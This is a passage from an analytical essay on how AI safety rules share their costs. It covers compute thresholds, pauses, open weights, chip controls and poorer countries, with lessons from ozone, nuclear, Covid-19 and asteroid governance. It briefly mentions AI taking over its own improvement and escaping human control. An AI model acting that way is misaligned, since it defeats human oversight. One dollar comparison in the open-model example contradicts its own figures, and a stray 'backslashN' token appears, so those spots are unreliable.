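Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained even one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. But most of the law's duties apply to individual models. When Anthropic releases a Claude model below the threshold, the law requires no transparency report and only encourages the company to report safety incidents. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, escaped regulation because of the threshold.

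Suppose two companies build models that are equally good at finding flaws in software. One trains its model efficiently, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while the other uses 2 × 10²⁶. The public faces the same danger from both models, but the law requires only the less efficient company to publish its risk assessment, because it used more operations.

Anthropic has asked legislators to remove this advantage. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't be sure, since most laboratories keep their figures secret.

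A lower threshold also has a drawback, because it could cover new models no more capable than older ones. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover new models that only match it. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold each year. USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models above the thresholds in California's then-new law. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵.

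Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that Kaplan described. Wherever a legislature sets the threshold, either some companies will pay for scrutiny of harmless models or the public will bear the risk from unexamined ones.

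A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists this among the methods that current rules often fail to count. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the definitions in the 2026 rewrite omit that provision. The change spares small companies that build on other people's models, but it leaves the public with less information about what they sell.

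*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and combining it with other measures as the technology changes. The developer of a model that turned out to be harmless would then have to file a notification and perhaps run some tests. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

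### Licences and pauses

Belfield imagines regulators eventually approving large training runs in advance, as they approve rocket launches. The main burden of such a licence is the delay, which established companies can withstand. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model gets a licence. A six-month review costs it $300 million, which may be all it has. A company that already sells a licensed model waits the same six months, but its customers keep paying for the old model, partly because the start-up's isn't available yet. The regulator could reduce this advantage by reviewing newcomers first or setting itself a deadline, though a deadline would be risky if the tests took longer than expected.

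A general pause delays the benefits for everybody, and the old and the ill are least able to wait. The pause's effect on competition depends on how governments or companies design it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each laboratory promise not to cross common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses principles for legislation that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

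Suppose the leading company's models score 100 on an ability scale and a follower's models score 60. Under a common limit of 110, the leader soon has to stop, while the follower can keep improving until it catches up. If a speed limit instead allows both to improve by 10% a year, after three years the leader is at 133 and the follower at 80, and the gap has grown from 40 points to 53. A leader should prefer the speed limit and a follower the common limit, even if experts think the two are equally safe.

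The choice of measure also affects which companies a limit would constrain. Pachocki proposed measuring, among other things, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before engineers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on the later stage. A company that gets most of its progress from later training could therefore improve its products a great deal without reaching the limit, while a company that relies on pretraining could not. The experts who best understand which measure is safest work for companies that could gain or lose from the choice.

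### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies. If such a model would help someone attack a water system or make a virus, people everywhere have a reason to want its weights kept off the internet.

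Relative to income, limits on open models cost the most for people who can't afford closed ones. Suppose running an open model on a shared computer costs $40 a year and subscribing to a closed model costs $240. One person earns $40,000 a year and would pay up to $300 for such a tool. Another earns $2,000 and would pay up to $100. If governments ban the open model, the first person buys the subscription and is $200 a year worse off, which is 0.5% of their income. The second goes without and loses $60 a year worth of benefit, which is 3% of theirs.

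The ban costs the richer person $200, or 0.5% of her income, and she still has the tool. The poorer person loses the equivalent of 3% of his income and is left without the tool, even though her loss is more than three times as large in dollars. The company that sells the subscription gains a customer.

Open models have advantages besides price. Local programmers can adapt one to a language that a foreign company doesn't think is worth supporting. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if a foreign government cuts off access to closed models, as the US government did to users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

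The damage is smaller if the limits apply only to the most dangerous new models. The poorer person can then keep using last year's open model, and loses only what the new one would have added. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, exempting open-source models from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Chips and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy, with close allies exempt. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, and in January 2026 began to consider sales of some fairly advanced chips to China case by case.

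Controls of this kind can keep dangerous capabilities away from an adversary and keep a country's companies ahead of foreign competitors. The harm to an excluded buyer is the same whichever purpose they serve. American chip makers lose sales, while American AI developers face weaker competition and perhaps shorter queues for chips. Blomquist and colleagues warned that the restrictions of January 2025 could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". The withdrawal of those restrictions removed the most obvious version of that threat, but it also showed how much other countries' access depends on who wins an American election.

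Belfield proposes a more cooperative use of chip controls. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and a treaty would let only certified countries import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. But the scheme raises the problem of fixed costs again, this time between countries. A regulator with a $10 million annual budget would cost about 12 cents per person in Germany and $10 per person in a country of one million, which probably has no frontier developer to regulate.

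Efficient training weakens the case for all such schemes. Belfield wrote that his scenarios would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, and backslashN draws that conclusion from Kaplan's disclosure. If a developer can build a dangerous model with a modest number of chips, controls on large purchases protect people less, but hospitals and universities in the excluded countries would still be short of chips for running ordinary models.

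Controls on models would distribute the burden differently from controls on chips. Suppose a government makes its companies get permission before they install certain models on computers overseas, but lets foreigners use the same models through a website or app. A student in Nairobi could still use those companies' chatbots, but a bank there might have to wait for permission to run a restricted model on its own servers, where no foreign government could switch it off.

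### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries use frontier AI but do not build it. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers in China and the United Arab Emirates, explain why such countries might object to safety rules made elsewhere. If the rules slow access to AI, poorer countries may lose a chance to develop. If these countries are not represented where the rules are made, they also risk being "locked out" of long-term decisions as well as near-term benefits.

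Losing more from a safety rule and having no say in it are separate complaints. If the US Congress orders a six-month review of a new medical AI model, patients in Ohio and patients in Ghana both wait. Only the patients in Ohio can vote against the legislators who ordered it, even if those in Ghana have fewer doctors and so lose more from the wait.

The language of public goods can make it harder to see who bears the burden of safety rules. Blomquist and colleagues discuss postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that apparently neutral international rules can be a means of economic control. If everyone is responsible for a shared good, a country that did almost nothing to cause the danger may end up with the same duties as the countries that caused most of it. Blomquist and colleagues also cite Nivedita Saksena's criticism of the public-goods framework for Covid-19 vaccines. Such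 critics say the framework treats governments as a remedy for market failures and so draws attention away from unequal access.

Poorer countries may still care about safety. A 2024 report by a group of Chinese researchers, which Blomquist and colleagues summarise, describes the ability to govern AI as a global public good and stresses balanced development. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, also from 2024, includes harnessing AI's benefits and minimising its risks among its priorities.

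Some people reply that safe AI would transform every economy, and that this might outweigh an unequal start. Blomquist and colleagues answer that a developing country's government can hardly justify ignoring distribution today because of a promise of abundance later. I think a government might reasonably accept such a promise if it came with an enforceable guarantee, such as access to medical models, but the laws in the table come with no such guarantee.

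### What poor countries might lose or gain

A stronger reply is that many safety rules cost poor countries almost nothing. California and New York put the expensive duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost those companies 1% of their revenue and they passed all of it on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise to $20.20, and people in poor countries would get the extra safety almost free.

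They may also need it more. A country with few hospital beds and no vaccine stockpile would struggle to cope with an engineered pandemic, and one that can't afford to replace old computers is more vulnerable to cyberattacks. In an article that Blomquist and colleagues quote, Gordon LaForge argues that people in the global South are more likely to be exposed to AI's risks and to miss its benefits unless they have a greater say. Their exposure to the risks is a reason to want stricter rules, but the chance of missing the benefits may be a reason to want looser ones.

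An invented example shows how the balance could tip. Two countries, one rich and one poor, each have 10 million people. A safety rule cuts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 1% to 0.5%, but it also holds up a diagnostic tool:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the pandemic happens | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Lives the rule saves each year, on average | 50 | 250 |
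| Lives lost each year without the tool, if it helps a little where doctors are scarce | 20 | 100 |
| Lives lost each year without the tool, if it helps a lot where doctors are scarce | 20 | 400 |

The rule saves a net 150 lives a year in the poor country if the tool helps only a little, but causes a net loss of 150 if the tool helps a lot. In the rich country, it saves a net 30 lives a year in either case. The two governments could therefore both be right to disagree about the rule, even if they agree about the danger of a pandemic.

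Researchers could replace several of these numbers with ones based on data. They could run trials in clinics with few doctors to find out how many lives an AI tool saves, and therefore how many a month's delay would lose. Records of earlier pandemics would help them estimate how much deadlier a pandemic would be in a poor country than in a rich one. The answer isn't obvious, because poor countries have younger populations and some diseases mostly kill the old. Researchers could also ask people who run open-weight models what they would do without them. If most would switch to a cheap closed model, limits on open weights would do less harm than is assumed in the argument about access.

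The effect of disclosure laws should be the easiest to measure. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers, who must sign up by 1 January 2027. Economists could then check whether these companies are more likely than exempt ones to raise prices, release models later or withdraw from poorer markets. If little changes, the fear that disclosure rules will shut poor countries out is probably exaggerated, though we would learn little from this about export controls or a pause.

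Better evidence could also show that a country benefits from a rule its citizens had no part in making, but its government might still object that nobody consulted it.

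## How earlier efforts against shared dangers divided the costs

In the late 1980s, richer countries agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and wanted other countries to adopt the same limits. The governments of China and India refused at first. Nobody can use up the ozone layer's protection or keep a country from enjoying it, so it fits Premises 1 and 2 about as well as anything could. If Premise 3 had also held, governments would have had little to discuss beyond the chemistry.

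### The ozone layer

The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes governments' responses mainly to what each expected to gain and lose.

Americans found the first step easy. They soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments would not follow. CFC exports mattered to Britain's trade, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, strongly influenced British policy. In 1983 the United States proposed that everyone else ban the sprays too, which would have protected Americans at almost no extra cost to them. The Europeans, who would have borne the cost, doubted the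 science and later accused the Americans of scaremongering.

Then scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and American producers made progress on substitutes. A DuPont executive had once told a Senate panel that the theory was purely speculative, but by 1986 the company supported international limits, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements. President Reagan's economic advisers calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them, so it had little of the usual temptation to let others pay.

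The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, let poorer countries delay their cuts for ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*). That did not satisfy China or India. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, quotes a former Indian official who thought it grossly unfair to make poor countries pay for a problem that others had created. The two countries also had bargaining power because they had more than a third of the world's people and their growing use of CFCs could have undone everyone else's cuts.

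The two sides reached a settlement in London in June 1990. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), delegates generally agreed on "equitable sharing" but disagreed about what shares would be equitable. Some wanted to use the United Nations scale of dues, which mostly reflects national income. Others wanted to charge each country according to how much of the chemicals it had used in 1986. Suppose a country had 10% of the donors' total income but had used 25% of the CFCs that donors used that year. Its share of a $240 million fund would be $24 million under the first formula and $60 million under the second. Chemistry could not settle which formula was fairer. The delegates chose the United Nations scale.

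The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Tieszen reports that China and India would not ratify it until donors raised the fund's first budget from $160 million to $240 million. Under Article 5, a developing country that cannot comply because it did not get enough money or technology can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

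By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Most of the money went to the countries with the most chemicals to remove. China had received a third of all the money by July 2009, while countries that use very little of these chemicals had been granted only about $350 million by 2025. But small countries also have to train technicians and customs officers, and they complain that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. Small AI companies might make the same complaint.

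The treaty's experts sit on a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bar the panel from evaluating or recommending policy. About half of its members should come from developing countries, and all must disclose their financial interests.

Even so, governments dispute its estimates. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) reports that the panel put the Fund's needs for 2027–29 at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", and other donors complained that earlier overestimates had left money unspent. China, Indonesia and others wanted donors to provide what the panel said was necessary. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that by November the panel had lowered its range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion.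 The Ozone Secretariat announced that governments then agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

That is 57% of the panel's lowest figure. The donors may have been right, since the panel had at first assumed, for example, that all 19 developing countries yet to ratify the latest amendment would do so. Either way, governments decided how much of the panel's estimated cost to pay.

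### Nuclear weapons

Nearly every government agrees that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and that it becomes more likely as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires much more of some countries than of others. The five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

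In return they received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear power and commits members with the technology to help them. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Countries without the bomb have complained ever since that the five have not kept the second promise. The five can reply that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Their critics answer that 12,000 is still enough for a catastrophe, that China is building more, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it.

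India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most governments did sign, though not necessarily because they believed in Article VI. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours give it up too, so it may be better off with the treaty even if the five recognised nuclear-weapon states never disarm. In that case, the treaty is a Pareto improvement for its members, and they are arguing about how unequally it divides the gains.

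The IAEA's inspectors decide whether they can account for a country's nuclear material, but a board of 35 governments decides what happens if they can't. In 2006 the board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council. The inspectors do not judge whether the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have negotiated in good faith on disarmament. The agency's budget also reflects this imbalance, since members fund most inspections through compulsory dues but most technical help for poorer countries through voluntary contributions.

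### Covid-19

Covid-19 threatened almost everyone, but not equally. Levin and colleagues (2020) combined infection surveys from many places and estimated that the disease killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds, 1.4% of 65-year-olds and 15% of 85-year-olds, which makes an infection about 1,500 times as deadly at 85 as at 25. Jones cites what Americans gave up in the pandemic as a guide to how much they would pay for safety, but an average doesn't show how those sacrifices were divided.

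Office workers could often carry on from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs typically paid more than the rest. Far fewer jobs in poorer countries could be done from home. Egger and colleagues (2021) surveyed households in nine low- and middle-income countries in the first months of the pandemic. The share that had lost income ranged from 8% to 87% across samples, with a median of 68%. Some of these households would have lost income even without restrictions, because frightened customers stay at home.

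Children were least at risk from infection, but many lost months of school. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared the test results of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils before and after their schools closed for eight weeks. The average pupil fell behind by about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure, so most pupils had learned little or nothing at home. The losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had less education. These losses occurred in a rich country with excellent internet access, after a short closure.

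Some patients also lost out because hospitals postponed their operations to make room for people with Covid-19. Partly as a result, England's waiting list for planned treatment grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to more than 7.7 million in 2023.

Governments compensated some of the losers after imposing the pandemic restrictions. Britain, for instance, paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Many poor countries could not afford anything similar. Pupils received much less than workers did, and lost schooling is harder for a government to replace than lost wages.

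Vaccines then raised the question of who would be protected first. COVAX, an international scheme to share them, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had reserved much of the early supply, and India, a major manufacturer, suspended exports during its own wave of infections. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. They also estimated that vaccines would have saved about 45% more lives in low-income countries if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

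Experts had more influence over how vaccines were distributed within countries. In December 2020 an American committee recommended vaccinating people over 75 at the same time as frontline workers, such as teachers and grocery staff, after health workers and care home residents. Its British counterpart put health and care workers near the front and otherwise went mostly by age, so a healthy teacher of 40 waited behind everyone over 50. The committees had much the same evidence about the virus, but the British one concentrated on preventing deaths, while the American one also gave weight to fairness and to keeping essential services running. Both positions are defensible, but epidemiology alone doesn't justify either.

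### Asteroid deflection

Almost nobody wants an asteroid to hit the Earth, and deflecting one seems feasible. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But deflecting an asteroid may mean moving its predicted impact point across other countries before it misses the Earth, so a deflection that falls short could put those countries at risk.

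A small push has a large effect if it comes early. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by v along its orbit, then after a time T the asteroid is about 3vT away from where it would have been. (The factor is 3 because a change of speed also changes how long each orbit takes.) A push of one centimetre per second, ten years ahead, gives

3 × 0.01 m/s × 316,000,000 s ≈ 9,500 km

The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so this would turn a direct hit into a miss, even allowing for the planet's gravity. But if the spacecraft breaks down after delivering 40% of the push, the asteroid moves only 3,800 km and still hits the Earth, in a different place.

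Suppose an asteroid is certain to destroy a city of one million people in country A. A deflection mission has a 90% chance of success, but if it fails, the asteroid will hit a city of two million in country B. The mission cuts the expected number of deaths from 1,000,000 to 200,000, so any government that counted lives equally would launch it. But people in the country B city, who were safe before, would now face a 10% chance of death. The mission passes something like the Kaldor–Hicks test, with lives in place of money, even though it shifts danger from one country to another.

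Engineers might be able to push the asteroid the other way, so that its path crossed an ocean, but that might take a larger spacecraft or have a lower chance of success. They can calculate the odds for each direction, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra risk country A should accept to spare country B.

Governments have had one minor test of how they would handle an asteroid threat. In February 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, a roughly 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The possible impact points stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. Further observations soon ruled out an impact. Astronomers share warnings through an international network, and a group of space agencies advises on missions, but governments have not agreed who would decide on a deflection or compensate any country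 harmed by it. A 1972 convention makes countries pay for damage that their space objects cause on the ground, but it is unclear whether that includes damage from an asteroid that a spacecraft has deflected.

This conflict disappears if the asteroid is large enough. One ten kilometres wide would be a catastrophe for everyone wherever it landed, so country B would lose nothing from a failed attempt to deflect it. That supports the defenders of the argument about AI, whose case was also strongest for extinction. Governments would still have to agree on who paid for the spacecraft, but that should be much easier to settle when everyone's survival is at stake.

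### Whether the bargain came before the experts

| Danger | Who objected | What they got | What experts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Developing countries | Later deadlines and a fund | Which chemicals did the damage, and what replacing them would cost |
| Nuclear weapons | Countries without them | Promises of technology and disarmament | Whether they could account for nuclear material |
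| Covid-19 | Workers, parents and poor countries | Wage support in rich countries, and late vaccines in poor ones | The predicted effects of restrictions and, in practice, much of the vaccine queue |
| Asteroids | Countries on the path, if a mission ever flies | Nothing yet | The odds of an impact, and which missions could work |

Participation in the ozone treaty depended on money as well as science. The discovery of the Antarctic hole and an international assessment in 1986 helped win European support, but China and India, which could read the same assessment, joined only after donors had promised to pay. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also attributes the treaty's success to this bargain between developed and developing countries. The assessment panel can stay out of politics because governments hold their political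 argument separately, when they refill the Fund every three years.

Experts are in a weaker position when the parties have not fully agreed on who owes what. India can consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair even if the IAEA's measurements are accurate. Societies had not agreed before the pandemic on what the young owed the old, or what employers and governments owed people who could not work, so scientific advisers took much of the blame for decisions that were partly about how to share the burden.

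Countries can address some shared dangers without bargaining over costs. Astronomers track asteroids and publish the odds of impact without a bargain because tracking is cheap and harms nobody. Bargains can also fail. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which was meant to limit greenhouse gases, exempted developing countries from cuts, and the United States never ratified it. According to Sunstein, influential studies suggested that Americans would pay far more than they gained. The same kind of concession that helped bring China into the ozone treaty thus helped keep the United States out of the climate treaty. Compensation worked for ozone partly because the total gains were much larger than the costs, which left plenty to share.

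### Similar bargains for AI

Several proposals for AI borrow from these treaties. Belfield's plan, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only countries with certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the production of AI chips depend on only one to three companies.

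Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure sites. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or to one country. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase. Countries outside the project would have much the same complaint as countries without nuclear weapons. Unless the project's treaty said when the inequality would end, they would also have no equivalent of Article VI to appeal to.

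Other proposals partly resemble the Multilateral Fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the United Nations Secretary-General has reported on voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a fund of $3 billion. The Multilateral Fund pays countries to comply with a specific treaty, and those that ignore its procedures lose their eligibility. Guterres's fund might do a lot of good, but it would not compensate anyone for accepting a precaution. Because contributions would be voluntary, it would also be as dependent on donors' willingness to give as the IAEA's technical help is.

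Companies could pay instead. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers would promise to give away a share of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs little to make while such profits are unlikely, which is a good reason to ask for it early. But the money would arrive only after the technology had succeeded, so it would not help people who lost from a delay.

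Under all these schemes, a country that holds back on AI could fall behind its rivals in science or war. The ozone treaty did not carry this risk, since a country that gave up CFCs lost a cheap coolant. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and either might refuse to stay second for any sum of money. Acting alone is also less attractive with AI than it was with CFCs. Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, so they could remove a large part of the danger alone. In the earlier example of ten equally risky AI developers, one that stops gives up all of its profits and cuts the total risk only from 9.6% to 8.6%.

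The danger from AI is also harder to demonstrate, because informed people still disagree enormously about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol a year before a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, but they already knew how large the hole was. Measurements of the air also help to expose cheating on the ozone treaty. In November 2026 governments were still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than their reported emissions imply. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so Belfield wants a register of advanced chips and inspections of data centres.

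Finally, DuPont could sell a different gas that kept food just as cold. No substitute yet offers everything a more capable AI might offer without the danger, although specialised medical systems might replace some of it. This makes compensation much harder to calculate. The Multilateral Fund can base a grant on what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory. To compensate a country for a two-year pause in AI development, negotiators would have to agree on what the missing models would have been worth there. They would probably also need far more money, since donors' total pledges to the Multilateral Fund since 1991 are about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

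## Which decisions experts can take and which need a political mandate

Under the ozone treaty, experts estimate the costs and governments decide how much to pay. Controlling AI risk also involves several decisions, and experts have a much stronger claim to some of them than to others. Premise 4, however, treats it as one task that a democracy either hands over or keeps.

### Six decisions about one model

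Suppose a company has trained a model that might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Somebody has to answer six questions about it:

| Decision | What evidence can settle | What evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | How much the model helps amateurs in tests | Which harms to count, and how cautious to be when data run out |
| How much risk is acceptable? | What the model's benefits are, and what people say they would accept | Whose risk tolerance counts |
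| Which precaution should the company take? | How well each one works and what it costs | Which people should bear the burden |
| Who pays? | Who would pay under each rule | Who ought to |
| Has the company obeyed? | Nearly everything | How severe the penalty should be |
| What should happen in an emergency? | What has gone wrong and what would stop it | How much harm from a false alarm is worth risking |

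Experts have the strongest claim to estimate the risk and check whether the company has complied. Because people can agree on all the evidence and still want different things, experts have the weakest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to divide the cost.

Choosing a precaution is partly a technical decision and partly a political one. Suppose a filter on an AI model's answers would make everyone as safe as a ban on publishing its weights. The filter would inconvenience biologists with innocent questions, while the ban would hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Experts can establish that the two are equally safe, but deciding which group should bear the burden requires a political mandate. If legislators have already decided to put poorer users first, experts can make the choice.

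The decisions also depend on one another. Legislators can't sensibly choose a level of risk before they know what it would take to reach it, so an agency could give them a list of options. For example, three months of extra testing might bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 1,000, and two years might bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The legislators would choose, and the agency would carry out their choice. The agency could still influence the result by leaving out an option it disliked, which is a good reason to let outside experts add their own.

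### Value judgements inside an estimate

Even the estimate may not be purely factual. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose testers think there is a chance q that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do harm M, and holding back a harmless one would do harm F. They should call the model dangerous if

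q × M > (1 − q) × F

If a pandemic would be nine times as bad as losing a useful model, testers should call a model dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. If a pandemic would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A tester who reports only "dangerous" or "safe" has therefore already decided how bad a pandemic is compared with the loss of a useful model.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability q and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is a good reason to ask an AI agency for probabilities instead of verdicts. At present, companies don't have to give any. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, a company may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate"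 or "critical". A legislator can't tell from such a word whether she would accept the risk.

Jeffrey's answer still leaves some value judgements, because somebody has to decide what to measure. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners, so a mine owner and a union could truthfully give opposite answers about whether mining was getting safer. An AI agency would have a similar choice between counting deaths and counting lost years of life. A virus that killed a million people aged 85 would take roughly as many years of life as one that killed 100,000 people aged 25.

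Experts also have to decide how to combine their opinions. Suppose half of them put the yearly risk from a model at 0.1% and half put it at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities, is 1%. If the legal limit were 2%, the choice of average would determine whether its developer could release the model.

Experts can still settle clear cases. If a model guides amateurs through every step of making a virus, experts will call it dangerous whichever average they use. In closer cases, an agency can publish its estimate under each reasonable method. If the methods lead to different decisions, legislators can choose which method to use, preferably before they know which company will benefit.

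### How nuclear regulators chose a number

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much risk of a rare disaster is acceptable. Congress told America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission spent several years defining its own safety goals, consulted the public, and published them in 1986.

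One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit came to about one in two million a year. Engineers also work towards a simpler target of serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by breaking each one into steps. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump fails one time in 100, that accident should happen once in 100,000 years. They then add up the rates of all the accidents they can think of. Engineers have tested thousands of pipes and pumps, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control.

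Britain's approach came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. The inspector, Frank Layfield, reported in 1987 that the public needed to know what risks the safety authorities were tolerating on its behalf. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator at the time, answered the following year with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which divides risks into three bands:

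- If a plant gives any member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, the risk is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances.
- If the chance is below about 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, the operator has to keep making the plant safer until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth.

The regulator chose the word "tolerable" because people may put up with a risk for its benefits without being content with it, and they expect someone to keep trying to reduce it. The middle band therefore combines a fixed limit with a continuing duty to reduce the risk, which would suit AI because safety methods change every few months.

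The limit itself would be harder to transfer. If a plant has 10,000 neighbours and each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, one of them dies each year on average. If an AI system imposes the same risk on eight billion people, the average is 800,000 deaths a year. The British regulator recognised this problem on a smaller scale and in 2001 proposed a separate limit for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

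California's AI law sets a threshold of about 50 people, much as the Frontier Act did in its July text. But it sets no maximum frequency, specifying only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". California's legislators decided how large a catastrophe has to be and left open how likely it may be.

Nuclear power also has substitutes. A strict limit may make electricity more expensive, but people can still get it from wind or gas. A strict limit on AI might mean giving up much more. With a γ of 2, Jones's average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth, which is 170 times what the British regulator would tolerate for a power station's neighbours. An official choosing between these two limits would have to override either her preferences or those of more cautious people.

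In both countries unelected regulators chose the numbers, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only legislators may do so. But the regulators published the numbers, invited objections, and left legislators free to pass a different rule. Outsiders can also compare the targets with experience. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had five serious meltdowns between them, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, much worse than the American target, though most of those reactors were not American.

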